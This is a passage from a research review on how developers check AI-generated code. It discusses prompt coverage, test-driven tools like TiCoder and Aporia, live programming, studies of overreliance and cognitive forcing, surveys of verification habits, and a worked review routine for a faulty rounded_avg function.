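Prompt coverage detected about two and a half times as many faults as code coverage. Code coverage found a few that prompt coverage missed, and together they detected 47 of the 88 faults on HumanEval+ and 44 of the 68 on LiveCodeBench.

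The comparison changes two things at once, because the model saw the faulty program when guided by code coverage and the marked prompt when guided by prompt coverage. A model that sees the faulty rounded_avg might infer that the call with 7 and 5 returns "0b0" and write a test that expects this. That explanation fits the results on HumanEval+, where tests guided by code coverage detected 30 per cent of the faults they triggered, compared with 53 per cent for tests guided by prompt coverage.

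Tambon and colleagues don't report results for tests written with the prompt but no marks, which would show how much the marks contribute. Some of the advantage may come from using the prompt to write tests, which a developer could do without computing coverage.

The researchers acknowledge that changes in surprise may capture only part of what it means to test a requirement, and that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning. They tested only two open models on Python problems with fairly short descriptions, not on long requirements documents or industrial software. Contest problems often present the task within a story, which makes it harder to match tests to requirements.

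### What a score of 1.0 leaves open

A score of 1.0 means that, according to a model, every listed requirement has a related test. The score is another coverage cue because a developer could easily read it as proof that the tests are thorough.

The three tests in the rounded_avg example score 1.0, but none of them tests rounding. The averages in the first two are whole numbers, and the third only checks the −1 rule. A program that dropped the remainder would pass all three but fail the benchmark's test with 560 and 851, where the average has to be rounded up. The parser treats rounding and binary conversion as one requirement because they share a sentence, so a test of the conversion counted as covering both.

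A test's expected answer can also be wrong. A test that expects "0b0" from rounded_avg(7, 5) concerns the −1 rule, and the faulty program passes it. In principle, spotlighting the rule should make this test more surprising, so the method shouldn't count it as coverage. But Tambon and colleagues related coverage to fault detection using benchmark tests, which come with reference answers, and they don't report how often a test with a wrong answer counts as covering a requirement. GPT-4.1-nano often wrote tests with wrong answers. On HumanEval+, even when prompt coverage guided the test writing, the new tests triggered 38 faults without detecting them, apparently because they expected the wrong result.

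The list of requirements may be incomplete too. The version of the rounded_avg prompt that Tambon and colleagues use has no rule for rounding halves, so the method can't flag such a rule as uncovered. Gaps like this cause many bugs. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 394 bugs in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. People could recognise 325 of them from an English description of what the code did. Between 44 and 47 per cent of those 325, depending on the model, arose because the prompt left something unspecified. For instance, a model might filter out records that the user expected to keep.

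A stricter check would count a requirement as tested only if some test fails on a program that lacks it. A developer could ask a model for a version of rounded_avg that drops the remainder and run the three tests on it. All three would pass, showing that rounding is untested. This check takes more work than computing a score and can't find requirements that nobody wrote down, but it relies on running code rather than on a model's estimate of what is related.

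### Asking the developer about one test at a time

Someone still has to decide the correct result for each test. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) leave this decision to the developer. Their system, TiCoder, uses a language model to generate several versions of a function and a set of tests. It runs every test on every version and shows the developer the test that best separates the versions. TiCoder then discards the versions that fail the test if the developer approves it, or those that pass if the developer rejects it. It can then show the developer another test.

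To choose a test, TiCoder scores each one by counting the versions of the code that pass and the versions that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. Suppose, for the inputs 7 and 5, three of five versions of rounded_avg return −1 and two return "0b0". A test that expects −1 scores 2/3. A test that all five pass scores zero, because the developer's approval would eliminate no versions.

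This rule works poorly when every version has the same fault. If all five lack the −1 branch, they all fail the test that expects −1, so that test also scores zero and the developer may never see it. Prompt coverage would still flag the −1 requirement, so it could help when several generated programs share an omission.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. *Intent Formalization* (2026) later calls them professional developers, but the original study lists nine as academics. Each participant did three short Python tasks, one with each version of the assistant. One version only showed five suggested programs. The other two first asked about two tests, and participants either judged whether each test was right or supplied the expected output.

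Each task had five programs. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty ones, and the fifth was correct. Participants had up to 15 minutes to identify the correct program or say that none was correct. They could run the code but couldn't edit it.

| Average result | Five suggestions only | Judged tests first | Supplied outputs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Seconds per task | 328 | 284 | 254 |
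| Reported mental workload (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Participants who judged tests were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the suggestions (p = 0.001). The accuracy gain from supplying outputs wasn't significant. Both ways of using tests significantly reduced mental workload, but neither significantly changed time or confidence.

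The TiCoder study is the strongest evidence in this report that a display can help programmers evaluate generated code, because it measured whether participants decided correctly and gave them a way to check the code. But the conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers had chosen tests that would each eliminate one or two faulty programs, and participants with fewer programs left had an easier choice. The study can't separate this benefit from any help the tests gave in understanding the task.

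Participants found it harder to supply an answer than to recognise one. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a generated test with 3 as the answer. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

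Still, everyone who judged the tests for another task noticed that both had the wrong expected answer. In Kaufman and Murali's assertion experiment, by contrast, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. One likely reason is that an assertion states a condition for all inputs, whereas each of TiCoder's tests covers a single call. Only about five people judged each test, though, so the difference may partly reflect which tests the researchers chose.

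To test TiCoder on many more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the developer with a program that took its answers from the reference solution. On HumanEval, one answer about a test raised the share of problems that GPT-4-32k solved from 60.7 to 76.1 per cent, and five answers raised it to 79.5 per cent. When the simulated developer also corrected wrong outputs, Fakhoury and colleagues report an average gain of 45.7 percentage points after five answers, but the individual results in their table average 33.5. They treat these gains as an upper limit because real developers make mistakes.

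### Showing values while the code runs

Live programming shows a program's values beside each line as it runs and updates them after every edit. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people check generated Python code. Eight participants used an editor with live values, and nine used the same editor with an ordinary button to run the code. Most of the 17 were students.

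Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with five suggested programs. One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of its suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs of different sizes, and two of its suggestions were correct.

All six failures to judge the suggestions properly were among participants without live values. In the letter-pair task, three people accepted programs that handled ties incorrectly. In the table task, three ran out of time before they could decide. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live programming can reduce both overreliance and undue distrust of generated code. The results are in that direction, but the difference wasn't significant in either task (p = 0.206). In groups this small, it would have reached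 significance only if at least five of the nine people without live values had failed and nobody in the other group had.

Five of the eight participants who had live values found the tie problem by noticing that several letter pairs had the same count. Of the three people who missed it, one never ran the code, and the other two tried only one suggestion on the given input. One of those two had relied on an incorrect comment that the program resolved ties alphabetically.

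Participants with live values also spent less time reading the suggestions, a median of 14 per cent of their time in the table task compared with 30 per cent for the others (p = 0.02). They reported lower workload on four of five measures in that task but on none in the letter-pair task, where much of the work was repairing the code.

Live values reveal a fault only if the program runs on an input that exposes it. The researchers had supplied a string that contained a tie. A live display of the faulty rounded_avg would show sensible values on every line for the inputs 1 and 5, but a negative count for 7 and 5, which should make a developer suspicious. The developer must still think of trying 7 and 5, and a list of uncovered requirements could help.

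### Newer tools that connect requirements, code and tests

Yuan and colleagues object that tests sample only some of a program's behaviour. Their tool translates the generated code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, and a language model then tries to link this description to the prompt. If part of the prompt has no counterpart in the description, the tool can have the user confirm whether the program should implement it. The description of the faulty rounded_avg would not include the −1 rule, so the sentence in the prompt that states this rule should stay unlinked. Unlike a language model's comment, a rule-based translation should describe only what the code contains. The language model can still link the wrong passages or miss a mismatch.

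With simulated users who had access to the reference solution, the tool raised the share of programs that passed all checks from 29–73 per cent to 65–94 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. It outperformed TiCoder and two other tools that involve the user. Some of the remaining failures involved requirements missing from the prompts.

In the study with real users, eight people, half of them professional programmers, each did two tasks with each of the four tools. They rated the new tool highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in it. The researchers chose tasks for which the initial program was wrong, so the study can't show whether the tool leads people to break correct programs.

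The number of questions may also limit the tool's use. With GPT-5.4, the tool asked about nine questions per general programming task but 86 per task on a benchmark based on finance papers. About 55 per cent of the finance questions led to changes in the code, so a developer would have to answer dozens of questions per task that changed nothing.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a tool that addresses missing requirements before an agent writes the code. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about how the program should behave, records the answers and generates a separate group of tests for each decision. The agent runs these tests as it works.

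Fourteen programmers added one feature to a conference management system with Aporia and another with Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, participants described the program's rules from memory, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. The rules they described contradicted the code 4.7 per cent of the time with Aporia and 12.1 per cent of the time with Claude Code (p < 0.001). One participant believed that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF.

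The result shows that participants understood their programs better, which matters when they decide whether to accept the code. It is weaker evidence that the tests helped, because the questions alone may have produced much of the improvement. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and they rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness but the tests only 3.3. Giving some programmers the questions and the list without the tests would show whether the tests added anything.

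## Interfaces and review routines that keep the developer checking

Tests and lists of requirements expose faults only if developers use them, and people often accept an AI's answer without checking it. One common explanation is that human thinking is biased towards quick, effortless judgements. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the cost of a check against the benefit of getting the answer right. (Helena Vasconcelos also led the study of uncertainty highlights.)

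### What a check costs

The researchers tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people who worked alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path crossed a wall.

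The first experiment varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Tracing the path saves little effort in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, but is much quicker than solving a large one.

In the second experiment, some people read the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The third experiment, a small exploratory one, made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 participants who had blue paths each saw three wrong suggestions and accepted none of them.

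In the fourth experiment, people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The fifth measured how much of a 100-credit reward people would give up to see the AI's path as well as its suggestion. They gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

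Most of these results fit the idea that people weigh costs and benefits. The results from the medium mazes fit less well. The researchers had predicted that highlighted paths would do better there than the bare suggestion, but they did better only than written directions.

The results don't extend to prompt highlights, because people can't use a coloured prompt to check the answer as they can with a drawn path. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues warn that explanations based on Shapley values, the kind FeatureSHAP produces, don't necessarily show whether the AI is right. A button beside the −1 rule would be much more like the blue path if it ran the call with 7 and 5 and displayed "0b0".

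A simple formula shows how cheap a check needs to be. Let p be the chance that a requirement is missing, L the time lost if the developer finds out later, and c the time the check takes. If the check is reliable, it is worth making when

p × L > c

Suppose a developer loses an hour by missing an omission. At the invented rates used earlier, a requirement with a low highlight score has a 25 per cent chance of being missing, so it is worth spending up to 15 minutes to check it. A requirement with a high score has a 5.3 per cent chance of being missing, so it is worth about 3 minutes. Calling rounded_avg with 7 and 5 takes seconds, so it is worth doing whatever the colour. The colour should affect only which checks the developer does first and whether to do the slow ones.

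Better models lower these limits. If they omitted only 2 per cent of requirements, a check on a high-scoring requirement would be worth about 36 seconds. A developer who had to open a file, set up some data and write a test would then be sensible to skip it. The remedy is to make the check quicker, since telling people to be more careful doesn't change how long it takes.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

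Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. In one, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

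The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. For comparison, some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.

| Average result | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
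|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient removed | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: AI's ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: both of the AI's choices accepted | – | 30% | 26% |
| All questions: right ingredient removed | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove (p = 0.003), but the small drop for the whole decision wasn't significant. Even with forcing, when the AI was wrong, people did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion.

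Forcing didn't improve overall performance either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient roughly 72 per cent of the time with immediate explanations and 67 per cent with forcing. This estimate suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for deciding before seeing the computer's answer. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences among them, so the effect of any one design is uncertain. They cite earlier work by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they made their own judgment before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Similarly, Kunar's participants missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before the computer's marks appeared.

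The forcing designs increased effort less clearly than the researchers expected. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. Forcing improved the whole decision more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, but they also trusted and liked these designs less. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist such designs and suggest reserving them for the few decisions where they are likely to help most.

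With generated code, a developer could decide first by writing down what rounded_avg(7, 5) should return before looking at the program. This takes a few seconds when the prompt states the answer, but it is less reliable when the developer has to work the answer out. For example, half of TiCoder's participants gave the same wrong output for one test.

### How people check generated code now

The most detailed recent evidence about current practice comes from scientists. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey, nearly all from the United States. Each respondent described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the accounts.

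| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Using intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Running automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asking another person to review it | 2.0% |

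About half the accounts included only one kind of check. People who ran the code often looked only at whether it finished without an error, especially in debugging, where 31 of 88 accounts included no other check. The faulty rounded_avg would pass that check for any ordinary input. For plots, one respondent wrote, "I probably accept it immediately". One person said they read less and ran the code more often as a project grew longer and more complicated.

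Some respondents did check the code against known answers. One made two small data files whose correct results were easy to work out, then ran the code on them.

Respondents' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable correlation (0.05) with the number of different checks they reported. Confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in doing the task without it (0.30) were better predictors. A developer's feeling of having checked enough may therefore be a poor guide to whether they have, although the survey didn't measure whether anyone's code was correct.

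The accounts probably leave out some checks. Respondents described a single episode from memory, and O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant automated tests. ChatGPT was the main tool for 62 per cent of respondents and Claude Code for 1.4 per cent, so the survey provides little evidence about people who supervise coding agents. Many agents run tests themselves, which may leave people with less reason to write their own.

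Professional developers described similar habits in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study based on interviews with 17 software engineers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022. The engineers checked suggestions by working through the logic, running the code or consulting documentation. One spent half an hour finding a single extra bracket in a long suggestion. Several found it tiring to keep switching between writing and reviewing code, and many judged the tool by their past experience with it. One engineer said that after seeing Copilot do something ten times, they felt fairly sure it would do it the eleventh time.

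More evidence may come from the 20 to 50 or so interviews with professionals that Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* They are starting from a survey of 163 professionals in Finland, which asked whether people check AI-generated code differently from human code. The interviews are meant to find out why people prefer some checks to others, where they choose to spend their effort, what counts as careful enough when a deadline is close, and whom they hold responsible when AI-generated code goes wrong. The researchers published the plan in July 2026, before doing the interviews, so it contains no findings on these questions.

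### Designs for missing and mistaken code

**Marks in the margin** are meant to show where code may be missing. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues suggested them after their experiment on uncertainty highlights but did not test them. In the faulty rounded_avg, a mark could appear just above the line that sets the total to zero. With only a symbol, the developer would have to guess what might be missing, so the mark should show the requirement, for example "Return −1 if n is greater than m?", and let the developer run a relevant call.

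**Links from each requirement to its code** would also help with omissions, because a requirement without a link would stand out. One person in the FeatureSHAP survey asked for such links. They could also make mistakes quicker to find, since clicking on the rounding rule would open the rounding step. However, a link shows only that some code relates to the requirement, so a branch with `n >= m` instead of `n > m` would still be linked. A tool could also link the −1 rule to an unrelated return statement. The closest tested design, by Yuan and colleagues, links the prompt to an English description of the code, but their study with eight people measured the whole tool and doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

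**A list of requirements that all start as unchecked** addresses both missing and incorrect code. Its main purpose is to keep developers from treating a highlight as proof that a requirement has been met. The −1 rule and the averaging rule would start with the same status, however dark or pale their highlights were, and only a test result or a decision by the developer could change it. The list should record "passed a test" separately from "someone read the code" because they are different kinds of evidence. Buçinca and colleagues count checklists among the forcing methods that doctors use, but nobody appears to have tested this version on generated code. Developers might tick everything without looking, especially if the list is long. The list also can't include a requirement that nobody wrote down.

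*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents **CopilotLens**, a tool that explains what a coding agent has changed. It is built on Kilo Code, an open-source agent. When the agent finishes a task, a side panel summarises the changes in each file, and clicking on a summary opens the relevant code. The developer can also request a deeper analysis of one change, which lists other parts of the project that probably influenced it, coding conventions it follows and alternative ways to write it. The analysis links each supposed influence to its source.

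These links could help a developer notice that a change doesn't fit the rest of the project. They are less useful for finding omissions, because the summaries are organised around files the agent changed. If the agent never wrote the −1 branch, there is no change to summarise. CopilotLens also reconstructs the agent's reasoning from its finished work, so its explanation may be plausible but not match what drove the model. Ye and colleagues chose this approach because it works with commercial models whose internals they can't see. They left evaluation for later work, so it is unknown whether CopilotLens helps anyone find faults.

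Wang and colleagues showed 12 more developers animated slides of three designs: confidence displays, usage statistics and controls. The confidence displays, which are aimed at likely mistakes, covered a whole suggestion, single tokens, and the model's familiarity with the kind of code in a file. One developer said they would use the marked tokens to decide where to review the logic more closely. Another warned that people might become "more likely to accept without critically thinking about a suggestion", or might reject good code because of the tool's low familiarity with the file.

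The statistics compared how often a developer accepted suggestions with how confident the AI was in different contexts. They were meant to correct mistaken expectations of the tool, but a high acceptance rate can mean that a developer accepts too many suggestions. Participants also worried that the numbers would be hard to interpret and that employers might use them to assess staff.

The controls let developers set the length and timing of suggestions, choose which files the AI considers, or ask for only suggestions that pass a security check. The security check is the closest any of the three designs comes to verification, because a tool runs it before the developer sees the code. None of the designs lists the prompt's requirements or shows which ones are missing. Participants mostly liked the slides, but the study collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone would make better decisions.

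**Onboarding**, the introduction a tool gives to new users, could correct the belief that unmarked code is safe or that a highlighted requirement is finished. Wang and colleagues suggest an interactive introduction that shows what the controls do. A similar one for highlights could show the faulty rounded_avg with its colours, have the developer call it with 7 and 5, and explain why the colours didn't reveal the fault. Nobody appears to have tested such an introduction. It probably wouldn't be enough by itself, because Buçinca and colleagues report evidence from medicine that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than earlier training does. Virk and Liu's participants also missed serious flaws even though every task carried a warning.

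### Highlights that are always on

Vitale and colleagues propose prompt highlights that take little effort to use and are always visible in the code editor. The maze experiments offer some support for this, because people are more likely to use help that takes little effort. A developer who has to request a highlight may do so only when they already suspect a problem, whereas a permanent one could draw their attention to a forgotten −1 rule whose highlight is pale.

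According to Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, a collection of resources for designing how people interact with AI, measures against overreliance can backfire. Always-on prompt highlights could backfire because the developer sees the colours before forming a judgement. In the meal experiment, people who immediately saw the AI's explanation accepted more of its wrong ingredients than people in the forcing designs. In the experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, highlighted answers made students more willing to accept wrong answers. Even if a highlight takes little effort to look at, it doesn't reduce the effort of checking the requirement.

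The HAX warning applies to cognitive forcing too. Developers may turn off a tool that makes them wait or answer questions before every suggestion, and then they lose whatever protection it gave.

The best compromise is probably to show highlights while a developer writes or revises a prompt, and hide them when the developer starts to review the code. Highlights carry little risk of overreliance during prompting because there is no code to accept yet. During review, the editor could keep them hidden until the developer has run a check for each requirement, with an option to reveal them earlier. An experiment could compare this arrangement with permanent highlights and with no highlights, and measure how many faults developers find and how many developers turn the feature off.

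### A review routine for rounded_avg

The following routine combines the evidence on tests, costs and early judgement. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The developer lists the prompt's requirements before looking at the code or any highlights. For rounded_avg, the list should separate rounding from binary conversion, which makes four requirements instead of three.

Writing the list also brings up the question of how to round halves, which the prompt leaves open. Two calls are enough to distinguish the usual rules:

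| Rule for halves | rounded_avg(1, 2), average 1.5 | rounded_avg(2, 3), average 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Round up | "0b10" | "0b11" |
| Round down | "0b1" | "0b10" |
| Round to the nearest even number | "0b10" | "0b10" |

The developer has to choose a rule or ask the person who needs the function. Suppose they choose the nearest even number, as in the benchmark's reference solution.

Next, the developer writes down the expected result of at least one call for each requirement, then runs the calls. The calls below also test the binary conversion, except where the expected result is −1.

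| What the call checks | Call | Expected | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging includes both ends | rounded_avg(1, 5) | "0b11" | "0b11" |
| Rounding 1.5 | rounded_avg(1, 2) | "0b10" | "0b10" |
| Rounding 2.5 | rounded_avg(2, 3) | "0b10" | "0b10" |
| Returning −1 when n is greater | rounded_avg(7, 5) | −1 | "0b0" |
| Not returning −1 when n equals m | rounded_avg(5, 5) | "0b101" | "0b101" |

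Only the −1 rule fails. The last call passes here, but it would fail if a later version used `n >= m`. For a longer prompt, a model could draft the list and the tests, as long as the developer compares them with the prompt before seeing the code. A measure such as prompt coverage could then help identify requirements that have no test.

The developer turns on the prompt highlights only after the test fails, because the failure makes them easier to interpret. It rules out the possibility that the −1 rule scored low because the model would have written the branch anyway. Unless the prompt states the rule twice, a low score now probably means that the model ignored it. The developer could move the rule to its own sentence near the start of the prompt, or add an example in which rounded_avg(7, 5) returns −1.

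A high score would suggest that the rule influenced the code, but the model may have applied it incorrectly, perhaps by swapping n and m when they were in the wrong order. Stating that the function must return −1 without swapping the inputs would then be more useful than moving the sentence.

The highlights are optional at this stage. For a single small function, adding the missing branch by hand or sending the failed test back to the model may be quicker. Diagnosing the prompt is more worthwhile if the developer will use it again, because a clearer rule could prevent the same omission.

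After any change to the prompt, the developer generates the code again and reruns every test, since a small change in wording can alter parts of the program that worked before. If the prompt now contains the example with 7 and 5, the tests should also include a new pair, such as 9 and 4, in case the new code handles only the example.
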